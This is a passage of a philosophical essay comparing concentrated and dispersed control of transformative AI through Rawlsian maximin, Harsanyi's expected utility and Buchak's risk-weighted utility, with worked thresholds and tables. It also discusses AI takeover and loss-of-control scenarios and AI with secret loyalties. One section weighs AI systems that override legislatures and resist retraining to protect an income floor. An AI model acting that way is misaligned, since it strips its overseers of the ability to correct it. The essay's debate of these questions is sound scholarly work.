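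The argument from publicity is stronger. Rawls wants people to be able to see that the reasoning behind their institutions is sound, and he thinks that complex estimates of everyone's welfare would make them suspicious of one another. Restricted utility also gives no clear standard for the minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says people would disagree endlessly about its size, and the better-off would repeatedly try to lower it. Under C, the group that pays the floor would also run the systems that estimate what the economy can afford. If it announced that the economy could afford a floor of 4 but not 10, outsiders could not check the calculation.

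The stability argument builds on Rawls's worry that people who live on a guaranteed minimum will feel left out and give up on public life. Transformative AI weakens this somewhat as a practical warning. A democracy in which millions of people have given up on politics is fragile, but a group whose AI systems do the policing could stay in power for centuries without anyone's support. Rawls would reply that by stability he meant that people support their institutions because they think them just. The argument remains a good objection to C, but it is no longer a reason to expect C to collapse.

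### Why rulers have needed people

So far we have assumed that the floor is certain. Rulers have often had selfish reasons to keep their people reasonably well off. 80,000 Hours points out that happy and healthy people work better, pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. If AI systems do the work and AI companies supply most of the government's revenue, these reasons disappear.

People have also had leverage because every large undertaking needed many of them to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. A nurses' strike can close a hospital today, but if AI systems do the nursing, striking nurses lose their pay without disrupting the hospital. Tax revolts also lose their force once the state no longer depends on the taxes.

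In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning warn of "no representation without taxation", in which citizens who live on payments from the state become its clients and lose the influence they had over it as taxpayers. They also worry that governments may be unwilling to introduce a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, until labour markets collapse. By then the people who need it would have very little bargaining power over how much it pays or how long it lasts.

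How much leverage people would lose depends on how much work AI takes over, and forecasts of that vary widely. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint, compares models of which occupations are vulnerable and finds that they disagree substantially. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks the effects could be unlike those of earlier automation because AI can do mental work, spread around the world, serve many purposes and matter to national security. He also says AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

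If people keep many valuable jobs, they keep some of their bargaining power. But an advocate of C can't rely on this, because it is hard to see how incomes could rise 95-fold unless AI did nearly all the work. In that case a strike would threaten nobody, so C's guarantee would be weaker.

Foreign aid is a better guide than pensions to how much the controllers might give people whose work they don't need. Governments support pensioners, but pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Recipients of foreign aid can't vote in the donor country, pay its taxes or threaten it, and rich countries as a group give well under 1 per cent of their national income in aid. In the cornucopia economy that Bostrom and colleagues describe, 5 per cent of output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. If the controllers gave 0.3 per cent, each person would get $2,400, which is less than today's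 median income.

The comparison is crude, because the controllers might be more generous to neighbours than voters are to foreigners, and they would be far richer than any government today. But it is a reason to doubt that people will pay for something just because they can easily afford it. A controller would have little to gain by breaking the promise of a cheap floor, but would still need some motive to keep paying for it.

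### Ways to enforce the promise

A constitution could make the floor a legal right that people could enforce in court. But courts depend on officials to carry out their orders and, in a crisis, on police and soldiers to side with the judges. Even in a democracy, a court may not protect a payment. In 2016, Alaska's governor vetoed about half the money for the annual dividend that the state pays its residents from oil wealth, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor who had promised full dividends, but under C they would have had no such election.

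The controllers might not need to break the law. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional American council of officials and AI executives that directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give one company 60 per cent of the computing power used for American AI, the council's economic models, which run on that company's technology, forecast a collapse. The president's proposal "dies quietly", and most citizens never learn that anything was wrong. The controllers could cut a guaranteed income in much the same way, by forecasting that the country could no longer afford it.

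Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want to extend checks and balances to cover such cases. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and businesses, and propose institutions through which the four would limit one another. They say their proposal presupposes a liberal democracy that can distribute power, which makes it a design for B. It could help prevent concentrated control, but it would not help people who already live under it.

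Outside auditors could inspect the accounts and the AI systems. 80,000 Hours considers audits a fairly tractable way to stop people from training AI to serve their own interests. It also warns that developers might give systems secret loyalties that even rigorous testing could miss, and that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. An auditor who discovered a plan to stop the payments would still need someone with the power to prevent it.

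AI systems that refuse illegal orders could be a better safeguard, since they could refuse as a soldier or clerk once would have. Suppose the systems that run the banks, factories and army will not carry out an order to stop lawful payments. The controller would first have to change the law or retrain the systems. If the controller also writes the laws, changing them is easy, so the systems would have to protect the guaranteed income even after the legislature had voted to end it, and they would have to resist retraining.

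Developers may be able to build a commitment to the income floor into AI systems. 80,000 Hours fears that systems with secret loyalties could pass them on to later generations of AI, and a commitment to the floor might spread in the same way. That could make the floor very secure, but it would also make mistakes in it very hard to correct, and the public would have to trust that the systems really had the commitment their makers described. Somebody would also have to build in the commitment before the group took control, because afterwards the group would have little reason to allow it.

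The problem with all of these safeguards is that whoever can force the controllers to pay has a share of the control. If a court or a set of AI systems can overrule the group, the group's control is incomplete, and C has moved some way towards B.

An advocate could accept this and ask for a narrow check that secures the income and leaves everything else to the group. This proposal is coherent and may be the strongest form of C. But a body able to compel the owners of the most capable AI would need great power itself, and it is hard to see why people would create such a body and then forbid it to stop the group from persecuting them. The check might also reduce wealth for the same reason that dispersed control does. If so, making the guarantee more reliable would reduce C's advantage over B.

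### Sharing capital instead of income

Rawls preferred a property-owning democracy, which spreads capital and skills from the start, to a welfare state that tops up low incomes afterwards. Visions for the Future, a Utrecht University website, explains that one aim of spreading ownership is to stop any class from using economic power to control others. The policies of a property-owning democracy include public funding for elections and limits on inheritance.

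Rawls's list of basic liberties does not prevent a state from spreading the ownership of AI companies. It includes a right to personal property, such as a home, but no right to own the means of production privately. He leaves that question to legislators. The owners of an AI company could argue that such a law was unwise, but not that it violated a basic liberty. For the same reason, workers could not claim a share in running the company as a basic right.

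Huang and Manning apply the idea to AI. They imagine one future in which most people live on a basic income and hope that nobody reduces it, and another in which people already have the devices, electricity, AI tools and skills they need when advanced AI arrives. In the second future, some people run businesses for a few hours a week and leave most of the work to AI. A basic income could help bring about the second future if it came early enough for people to invest in themselves. Huang and Manning also suggest public allocations of computing power, and national funds that own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. Their model is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans.

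Some of these proposals would stay effective longer than others. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that the scarce factor in an economy with transformative AI will be the physical capital that AI software needs, such as computers and robots, and that the share of income going to its owners would gradually approach 100 per cent. If so, training people to work alongside AI may help for a few years but will eventually do little for their incomes. According to the paper, only policies aimed at this capital would still reduce inequality. Examples are universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in it, and a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income.

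The link to capital income matters a great deal in a fast-growing economy. Suppose a floor of $35,000 takes 5 per cent of output at first. If the economy doubles five times and the payment stays the same, the floor will take less than 0.2 per cent. Almost all the new wealth will have gone to the owners of capital, even though the promised income is still being paid. C as described earlier has this defect because its floor is a multiple of today's income.

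A personal stake in capital could pay the same amount as a basic income linked to that capital, but it would be harder for a government to take away. A government can reduce a basic income in its next budget, whereas taking people's shares means confiscating property, which is more conspicuous and in many countries needs a court's approval. This protection disappears if the controllers can ignore the courts, because property rights, like a basic income, are legal promises that someone must enforce.

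Even shares that carry votes may not give their owners control. Furendal (2024) notes in *Collective ownership of AI* that thousands of people can own a company while its managers make the decisions. Some AI companies also have two classes of shares, so that the founders keep most of the votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is the controlling shareholder, the chair and the chief executive.

Furendal also considers public ownership. A state could fund AI research, offer a public alternative to private models at a fixed price, buy shares through a sovereign wealth fund or nationalise the companies. Few other bodies could afford to build such systems. He cites estimates that Google spent about $900 to train its Transformer model in 2017 and about $190 million to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. But if the state is not democratic, a small political elite can abuse public ownership, and control would again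 be concentrated. Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling where private ownership could concentrate power enough to threaten the institutions that protect justice and democracy. An elite would also gain most by capturing the state in those cases.

Westerstrand (2025) argues in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* that regulation alone cannot deal with the power of technology companies, so the companies should count as part of Rawls's basic structure and take on duties of justice. Such duties might influence what engineers and executives are willing to do, and they would give the public a standard to judge them by. But they don't solve the problem of the guarantee, because a controller who ignores the law could ignore these duties too.

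Spreading ownership therefore protects people only if their shares carry votes and a vote can remove the managers. Norway had elected governments long before an oil company found large reserves off its coast in the late 1960s, and it was able to tax the oil heavily and put the revenue into a public fund. Citizens who wanted to do the same with AI would need to act while courts could still make the companies obey.

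## Arguments for dispersed control that do not use maximin

A party who rejects maximin may still prefer dispersed control. If nobody can enforce a controller's promises, there is some chance of a very bad outcome, and nearly every sensible decision rule gives that chance some weight. The rules differ on how large the chance must be before a party should give up the wealth that concentrated control offers.

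### Harsanyi's aeroplane

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi imagines someone in New York who gets two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but she would have to take a plane that might crash. The worst outcome is a poor job if she stays and death if she goes, so under maximin she has to stay, however safe the plane is and however much she wants the Chicago job. Harsanyi thinks that anyone who really lived by this rule could never cross a street or get married, and would soon end up in a mental institution.

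He finds it irrational that a tiny risk can settle the whole decision. This happens in the earlier comparison of incomes. If a good controller were certain, maximin would favour concentrated control with no guarantee (A), at 100 times today's typical income, over dispersed control (B), at 30 times. With a one-in-a-trillion chance of a bad controller, who leaves people with 0.1 times today's typical income, maximin would favour B.

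Harsanyi also denies that people can avoid estimating probabilities by using maximin. Suppose a voter can choose one of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. A voter who picks the first bet is acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. Harsanyi argues that anyone who follows maximin is likewise acting as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain, and he sees no justification for that.

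In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) replied to other examples of Harsanyi's, about the difference principle. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. The difference principle seems to favour the cancer patient, who is worse off. Rawls answered that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", and was never meant for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He pointed out that a country also has to decide whether its scarce doctors should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people a decision would have to involve before different moral principles applied.

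Harsanyi seems right that size makes no difference to his medical example. But his aeroplane example is about uncertainty, not distribution, and Rawls can answer it better with his three conditions for using maximin. The traveller's New York job is a poor one, so her guaranteed minimum isn't satisfactory, and airlines' safety records give a good estimate of the risk. Rawls would therefore not recommend maximin to her. The AI case also differs from hers because the risk is not tiny. Even the optimistic 2026 post about secure rulers put the chance of very bad outcomes at 1 to 10 per cent.

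Harsanyi would still want the parties to weigh liberty against wealth. He thought that economic growth in a poor country often requires concentrating much power in the government, and perhaps curtailing, but not completely suppressing, some civil liberties. He questioned whether a moral philosopher had any standing to tell such countries that no amount of development could justify this. An advocate of concentrated control over AI could raise the same objection, but Harsanyi was writing about people for whom growth might mean enough to eat. Parties choosing between A and B would have about $105,000 a year without concentrated control, so they need to know how much more income is worth to someone that rich.

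### How likely a bad controller has to be

Let U(x) be the value a party places on an income of x times today's typical income, and let q be the chance of a bad controller. The expected utility of A is then (1 − q)U(100) + qU(0.1), and that of B is U(30). B is better whenever q is greater than

[U(100) − U(30)] / [U(100) − U(0.1)].

The numerator is what a good controller would add to what people would have anyway. The denominator is the difference between what people would have under a good controller and under a bad one. This formula gives the earlier thresholds of 70 per cent for a party who values every extra dollar equally and 17 per cent for one who values every doubling equally.

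For both of these parties, the value of income grows without limit. Suppose instead that it levels off, following the curve x/(1 + x). Today's typical income then gives a person half the value that money could ever give them. An income 30 times as high gives 97 per cent of it, and one 100 times as high gives 99 per cent. The threshold falls to 2.5 per cent. The table also shows what happens if a good controller would make people richer still, with everything else unchanged.

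| How a party values income | B is better above this chance of a bad controller, if a good one gives 100 | If a good one gives 1,000 | If a good one gives a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every extra dollar counts the same | 70% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Every doubling counts the same | 17% | 38% | 65% |
| Value levels off, as x/(1 + x) | 2.5% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Maximin | any chance at all | any chance at all | any chance at all |

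In the first two rows, an advocate of concentrated control can overcome almost any doubt about the controller by promising enough wealth. In the third row, no amount of wealth would persuade a party who put the chance of a bad controller at 4 per cent.

The guaranteed-minimum condition therefore brings expected utility close to maximin, as Rawls accepted. If people cared nothing for income above 30, the formula's numerator would be zero, and B would be better at any chance of a bad controller. The unacceptable-outcome condition affects the denominator, which grows as the outcome under a bad controller gets worse, lowering the threshold. For a party who values every doubling equally, the threshold falls from 17 to about 10 per cent if a bad controller leaves people with 0.001 times today's typical income instead of 0.1. Harsanyi accepts that maximin gives reasonable results where it roughly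 matches expected utility, so he and Rawls could both choose B for a party whose curve levels off, though for different reasons.

The result depends on the curve, and a curve for income leaves out a much longer life, the gain that was hardest to reconcile with Rawls's condition. Suppose people would have 80 healthy years under dispersed control, 800 under a good controller and 40 under a bad one, and that every year counts the same. The threshold is then about 95 per cent. If a cruel controller instead kept people alive for 400 years of misery, each as bad as a healthy year is good, the threshold would be 60 per cent. These figures assume that dispersed control would never produce the life-extending treatments. If it only delayed them, the threshold would be far lower.

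### Wealth and power lose value as they grow

Bostrom and colleagues argue for a wide distribution without imagining an original position. They say real people are already partly behind a veil of ignorance, because nobody is sure when, where, or by whom advanced AI will be created. Most people value extra wealth less as they get richer, so they would generally benefit from something like an insurance scheme that shared some of the gains.

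With the earlier incomes and a 10 per cent chance of a bad controller, A gives an average income of about 90. To insure against that chance, a party who values every doubling equally would accept a sure income as low as 50 instead of A, and a party whose curve levels off would accept one as low as 9. The first party would therefore turn down B's 30, while the second would gladly take it.

Harsanyi gives a reason to think that the curve is flatter than people's own ambitions suggest, as part of his explanation of why one generation need not make enormous sacrifices to enrich the next. A pay rise also brings status if the neighbours do not get one, but that benefit disappears if everyone's income rises together. He also thought that a society which inherits great wealth, and feels little pressure to work, may lose some of its ability to enjoy life. That loss would probably have set in by the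 time everyone had 30 times today's income, so it has little bearing on the step from 30 to 100. The point about status does apply to that step, because A makes everyone outside the controlling group richer at once.

Bostrom and colleagues make a similar argument about power. They think most people would much rather be certain of having power over their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of power over none. Both options give power over one life on average, so anyone with this preference must value power over the other nine lives at less than nine times power over their own. For example, if the value of power grows with the square root of the number of lives, the certain option is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.32.

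The same reasoning would apply if one person held power over all eight billion people. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone would still expect power over one life on average, but by the square-root measure the prospect would be worth only about 0.00001. Spreading power evenly gives the same average without the gamble, so it is better for anyone who values each additional unit of power less than the last, even if they don't focus on the worst case.

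The paper presents the preference as plausible and cites no survey for it. Some people would gamble everything for a chance to rule, and a party might represent one of them. But a few such people would not change the result much, since the party is far more likely to represent someone else.

It is less clear how much this supports dispersed control over AI. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people should keep a decent degree of control over their own lives and immediate circumstances, perhaps through inalienable rights. A generous ruler could allow that while keeping sole control of the AI systems. The argument supports dispersed control only if we add the premise that people's control over their own lives is not secure if someone else can take it away at will. That premise seems right, given how hard it is to enforce even a promised income against a ruler with sole control of AI.

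They also appeal to international agreement that individuals should have substantial rights and power, as set out in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two covenants that followed it. Nearly every country has ratified these covenants, but China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

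Another of their arguments concerns risk rather than preferences. Building superintelligent AI may endanger everyone, including a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it, so fairness requires that she also receive a reasonable share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this to say that policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, even if no harm results. This is a good reason to share the income, but because the compensation could be money, it would support sharing control only if people were also entitled to a say over the risk itself.

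### Caution as a separate ingredient

The calculations so far assume that a party maximises expected utility, so any caution has to come from the shape of the party's utility curve. Harsanyi thought caution belonged there, and that people's gambles reveal the curve. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he must value $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as $5. Rawls objected that the curve measures attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that it measures how important the possible gains and losses are to the person.

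Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, separates how much a person values an outcome from how cautious they are. In her theory, a choice depends on how much the person values each outcome, how likely they think it is, and their risk function, which represents how far they will accept a worse result if things go badly in exchange for a better one if they go well. She calls this rule risk-weighted expected utility.

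To apply the rule, a person starts with the full value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If the weight equals that chance, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person could use the square of the chance, so that an improvement with a 50 per cent chance counts for a quarter of its value. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes the weighting as taking account of both the chance of the outcome itself and the chance of getting something strictly better.

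In Buchak's example, a worker is deciding whether to leave a dull, stable job worth 4 for a start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of failure (worth 1), a 50 per cent chance of moderate success (worth 4), a 29 per cent chance of great success (worth 6) and a 1 per cent chance of amazing success (worth 7). The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, just enough to make the move worthwhile. A worker who squares the chance of each improvement counts a sure 1, then an extra 3 with a weight of 0.64, an extra 2 with a weight of 0.09 and an extra 1 with a weight of 0.0001. The total is 3.10, so this worker stays.

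Under concentrated control (A), people are sure of 0.1 and gain another 99.9 if the controller is good. If every dollar counts the same and the party squares the chance of that gain, A is worth 0.1 + 99.9(1 − q)², where q is the chance of a bad controller. This is less than B's 30 once q is above about 45 per cent, compared with 70 per cent under expected utility. Squaring the chance lowers the threshold from 17 to 9 per cent for a party who values every doubling equally, and from 2.5 to 1.3 per cent for one whose utility curve levels off. Buchak considers only uncertainty about which person one will be, so applying her rule to uncertainty about the controller extends it beyond her own use.

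The theory also gives a reply to Harsanyi's point about bets. A party who values every dollar equally and chooses B need not believe that a bad controller is at least 70 per cent likely. They may think the chance is 50 per cent and care more about what happens if things go badly.

### How cautious should a party be?

Buchak answers this by considering choices people make for others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and he is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. He might reasonably choose heat for himself, but someone choosing for him without knowing his attitude to risk should choose ice. Learning that most people would risk the heat doesn't change this if a sizeable minority would refuse. Choosing an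 ice cream flavour for him is different, because it makes sense to pick one that most people like.

She concludes from cases like this that people who choose for someone else should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, unless they know that the person's attitude differs. This is close to Rawls's idea of the parties as trustees, but she does not end up with maximin. She says that someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident is consistent but unreasonable.

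Her explanation is that whoever makes the choice must be able to justify it however things turn out, and that worse results need stronger justification. People who have 30 under dispersed control could complain that a good controller would have given them 100, but it is a strong reply that they might have ended up with 0.1. People who ended up with 0.1 could complain that dispersed control would have given them 30, and telling them that they might have had 100 sounds irresponsible. But Buchak thinks the better-off are owed a justification too, so she would not let the worst case decide everything.

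She does not specify the most cautious reasonable risk function. Someone who squares the chance of winning would give up a certain good for an even chance of a prize, with nothing otherwise, only if the prize were more than four times as valuable. Cubing the chance would mean requiring a prize more than eight times as valuable, and the threshold for rejecting A falls to 33 per cent if every dollar counts the same. Raising it to the tenth power would mean requiring a prize more than 1,000 times as valuable, which few people would call reasonable, and even then the threshold is about 11 per cent. So a party who accepted the 1 to 10 per cent estimate would not reject A out of caution alone. They would also need to value extra money less as they got richer, or to count the loss of their say as a serious harm.

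*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that extending Buchak's approach to uncertain prospects leads to choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people, and to choices that guarantee a worse distribution. In an invented example of the second problem, one policy gives everyone 30. Under another, a coin toss decides whether everyone gets 32, or half the people get 128 and the rest get nothing. If a party weights each increase in payoff by the square of the chance of getting it, both results of the toss are worth 32, so the second policy is sure to produce a distribution that the party ranks above 30 for everyone. But a party who considers the toss and their unknown position together faces a one-quarter chance of nothing, a one-half chance of 32 and a one-quarter chance of 128. That prospect is worth 24, so the party chooses 30 for everyone.

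This seems a serious problem for a general theory of justice. It matters less for the comparison of A and B, where everyone outside the controlling group gets the same income once the controller's character is known. The thresholds in that comparison describe how a cautious person would choose for themselves or for someone else, and they don't depend on Buchak's further claim that society should rank distributions in the same way.

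### Many controllers with different values

Dispersed control also spreads the risk that those in charge have bad values. If one person decides what the most capable AI systems do, that person's worst convictions can shape everyone's future. A larger, more varied group is less likely to share them.

In the earlier invented case, a sole ruler has a 17 per cent chance of being terrible, because terrible people compete harder for power. If nine people gained control separately, each with that same chance, and decided by majority vote, the chance of a terrible majority would be about 1 per cent. But a group that seizes power together would probably consist of colleagues or political allies, chosen partly because they agree. If all nine always shared the same values, the chance would still be 17 per cent. The benefit of adding members therefore depends on how independently they came to their views,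 and adding more to a close-knit group does little good.

A minority with good values can also achieve a lot if each controller directs their own share of the resources. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output would give everybody in the world an excellent quality of life. What matters most then is that the state gives something. Suppose one person in ten would give away 1 per cent of whatever they controlled, and the rest would give nothing. A sole controller would have a 90 per cent chance of giving the poor nothing. If 100 people held equal shares and ten of them were givers, their gifts would add up to the full 0.1 per cent. The expected total given is the same in both cases, but the first 0.1 per cent does far more good than the next.

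Controllers who want different things can also bargain. One might care a lot about ending factory farming and little about distant stars, while another cares about the stars and not about what people eat. Each can give way on what matters less to them. A sole ruler has no other controller to bargain with, so anyone who cares about something the ruler does not can only ask for it as a favour.

A party behind the veil of ignorance has a more direct interest in this variety, since they may represent someone with unusual convictions. If one person in 1,000 shares those convictions, the chance that a sole ruler does is 0.1 per cent. With 1,000 controllers picked at random, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is almost 100 per cent. One sympathiser among the controllers does not guarantee good treatment, but is much better than none.

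Ten thousand people drawn from every part of the world would therefore provide nearly all the benefit of adding controllers, while leaving the other eight billion without a say. The argument from variety is strong against rule by a single person or a small circle of allies, but weak as a case for democracy, which has to rest on what people lose when they cannot remove those in power.

Variety can also bring in dangerous people. If one person in a million would destroy everything given the chance, a group of 1,000 randomly chosen controllers would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a group of a million would have a 63 per cent chance. How much this matters depends on whether a single controller could do the damage alone or the others could stop them.

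## Catastrophes under dispersed control

So far, we have assumed that dispersed control (B) gives everyone a steady 30 times today's typical income. That leaves out the chance of a catastrophe while many people, companies or governments share control. If one person could do enormous harm with a very capable AI system, it may be safer for only a few people to have one.

### How wide access could end in disaster

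*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names racing and proliferation among the factors that worsen the risks from advanced AI. Proliferation gives a wide range of actors, including terrorists and rogue states, access to powerful AI. Very few people would want to cause a catastrophe, but wide access gives those few the means. Bostrom and colleagues consider an extreme case in which superintelligent AI leads to a cheap, easily built technology that could destroy humanity. They think stopping everyone from building it could require extreme and novel forms of global agreement and surveillance.

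Racing gives developers a reason to be careless. Suppose two companies could each spend six months testing a new system, and both would prefer that both of them test. A company that tests while its rival doesn't will lose customers, and one that skips the tests while its rival runs them will gain some, so each has a reason to skip them whatever the other does. Bostrom and colleagues add that developers in a race may reject control methods that need a lot of computing power or make a system perform worse.

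A developer could also lose control of a system that pursues aims nobody intended, and each additional developer adds to this risk. Even AI that is useless as a weapon can add to the danger if it helps people do AI research, because more groups can then build the most capable systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that having more such groups makes a coordinated pause harder.

The optimistic 2026 post, which argues that secure power improves rulers, also relies on these dangers. It argues that past balances of power lasted partly because nobody could quickly invent new forms of power. If AI can design better AI and new weapons, whoever strikes first may win, which favours the most ruthless. Preventing this would require close monitoring of computers and factories, which would have to become more intrusive as both got smaller and cheaper. Whoever ran the monitoring would have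 much the same power that dispersed control was meant to prevent.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that drastic measures might be necessary, and want somebody to be able to stabilise the world in time if cooperation would otherwise fail catastrophically. This might mean intensive global surveillance, or a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. But surveillance that saved people from an attack could also stop them from removing a ruler.

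### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders get better AI too. A bank can search its own software for flaws with the same kind of AI a thief would use, and it can start earlier because it has the code. An attack with several steps also fails if defenders stop any one step. If three independent safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.

The optimistic post answers that defenders would have to succeed against every kind of attack, including kinds that nobody has thought of. If there are ten kinds, and the defences against each independently have a 99 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all hold is about 90 per cent. Both calculations are right. Extra safeguards quickly reduce the risk from a known attack, but each new kind of attack may need new safeguards. Which effect is larger depends on how fast AI would produce new kinds of attack, and there is little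 evidence about that yet.

The same author thinks that wide access to today's AI probably makes the world safer, and objects only to wide access to AI that could rapidly create much better AI or weapons of mass destruction. A society could therefore let everyone use the weaker systems and restrict access to the strongest. People could use the weaker systems to organise and check official claims, which would make oppression harder. But a group with a large enough lead could probably still overpower them, so it matters a great deal who controls the strongest systems.

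### Sharing control without sharing the systems

Control of AI can be dispersed without giving everyone a very capable system, just as an army can be under democratic control without every citizen having a tank. Under joint control, for example, several independent bodies could have to approve any important use of the strongest systems. Suppose there are seven bodies, each with a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and approving anything, and a separate 10 per cent chance of refusing a proper request. The right number of approvals to require depends on whether it is worse to allow an improper use or to block a proper one.

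| Approvals needed | Chance that corrupt bodies could misuse the systems | Chance that refusals would block a proper use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 10 million | 52% |

The first row, which is like giving each body its own system, is by far the most dangerous. But the other rows look so safe only because the figures assume that the bodies go wrong independently. As with the nine controllers earlier, most of the protection disappears if the bodies all take orders from the same political party.

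Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest centralising some functions without putting one body in charge of everything. Their examples include independent oversight bodies that can compel companies to produce evidence, and public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens do not depend entirely on companies' systems. They compare this to a federal constitution, in which a bill of rights limits both the central government and the local ones.

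Letting inspectors shut down a site, but not give orders to its AI systems, seems the best reply to the worry that preventing disasters would concentrate power again. An inspector could still do a lot of damage by shutting down the wrong site, but could not use the systems to rule. Surveillance is harder to make safe, because anyone who knows what everybody is doing can threaten them. The optimistic post suggests that encryption might let many parties share the monitoring, with AI systems that answer questions about security and reveal nothing else. This is only a suggestion so far, and it would have to work for a very long time.

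Accidents can also happen under concentrated control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces, so a fault in one service could affect many businesses at once. It also points out that several parties can lose control at the same time, so control is not always zero-sum. If a sole ruler's AI stopped obeying, the ruler would lose control without the ruled regaining it.

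*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that the consequences depend partly on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. It says that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentration must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Predictions of catastrophe from wide access should meet the same standard. It is easy to explain why correction fails when nobody can remove the controller, but under shared control one would have to describe a disaster that happened too fast, or spread too far, for the others who share control to stop.

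### When every arrangement has the same worst outcome

Good design may make a disaster under dispersed control unlikely, but it can't make one impossible, and maximin ignores likelihood. Suppose a failure of dispersed control would leave people with a tenth of today's typical income, the same as under a bad controller.

| Arrangement | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
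| A: concentrated control, no guarantee | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B: dispersed control | 30 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Maximin can no longer rank A and B. They would tie even if A had a 99 per cent chance of ending badly and B had a 1 per cent chance.

A defender of B could deny that the worst outcomes are equal. If dispersed control fails because everyone dies, the people alive at the time suffer a terrible loss, but people under a cruel, irremovable ruler may suffer all their lives, and so may their descendants. The parties do not know which generation they belong to, and each represents someone who lives at some point, so they might fear the ruler more than extinction. But Rawls also has them care about their descendants, so extinction would still matter to them.

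Dispersed control could also end in sole control if the holders fought one another, and the winner might be the most ruthless. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a similar danger in a race between countries to build superintelligent AI. Even if the United States won, the few people who controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, and liberal democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence. So the worst outcome of sole control is also possible under dispersed control, and a sole ruler could lose control of the AI and cause the extinction that people fear under dispersed control.

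### Comparing the next-worst outcomes

One way to break a tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes, a rule economists call leximin. These are 100 under A and 30 under B, so leximin favors A. Maximin favored B earlier, so admitting that B could fail is enough to reverse the choice.

The trouble with this rule is that its answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. A controller could turn out good or bad, and dispersed control could hold or fail, which makes four combinations. A gives people 0.1 in the two where the controller is bad and 100 in the other two. B gives them 0.1 in the two where dispersed control fails and 30 in the other two. The two worst outcomes are the same under A and B, so the rule compares the next worst and favors A, 100 to 30.

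If we divide bad controllers into cruel ones and greedy ones, both of whom leave people with 0.1, there are six combinations. A gives 0.1 in four of them and B in only three, so the fourth-worst outcome is 0.1 under A and 30 under B, and B wins. Dividing the failures of dispersed control into attacks and accidents would make A win again. These divisions change the winner without changing anything about the world. Avoiding this problem would require asking how likely the bad outcomes are instead of counting the ways to describe them.

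Minimax regret, which compares shortfalls, does not depend on the list, but it now favours A however a party values income. B's largest shortfall is the difference between 100 and 0.1, which occurs if B fails when a controller would have been good. A's largest shortfall is only the difference between 30 and 0.1. When B could not fail, a party who valued every doubling of income equally would have chosen B under this rule.

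### Counting only realistic threats

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more promising remedy in 2006, when he used Rawls's conditions to defend a precautionary principle. On such principles, roughly, people should guard against serious harm even before scientists are sure it will happen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Gardiner endorses maximin when Rawls's three conditions hold and the outcomes are in some adequate sense "realistic".

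Gardiner says that his principle fits the purchase of insurance. It works there because the cautious option has no terrible outcome of its own. Someone who insures a house loses the premium at worst. The fourth condition would make maximin useful again for AI if it removed the terrible outcome from only one of the two arrangements. If joint control had no credible way to fail, B's worst outcome would be 30 again and B would be the maximin choice. If secure power reliably made rulers good, A's worst outcome would be 100 and maximin would select A.

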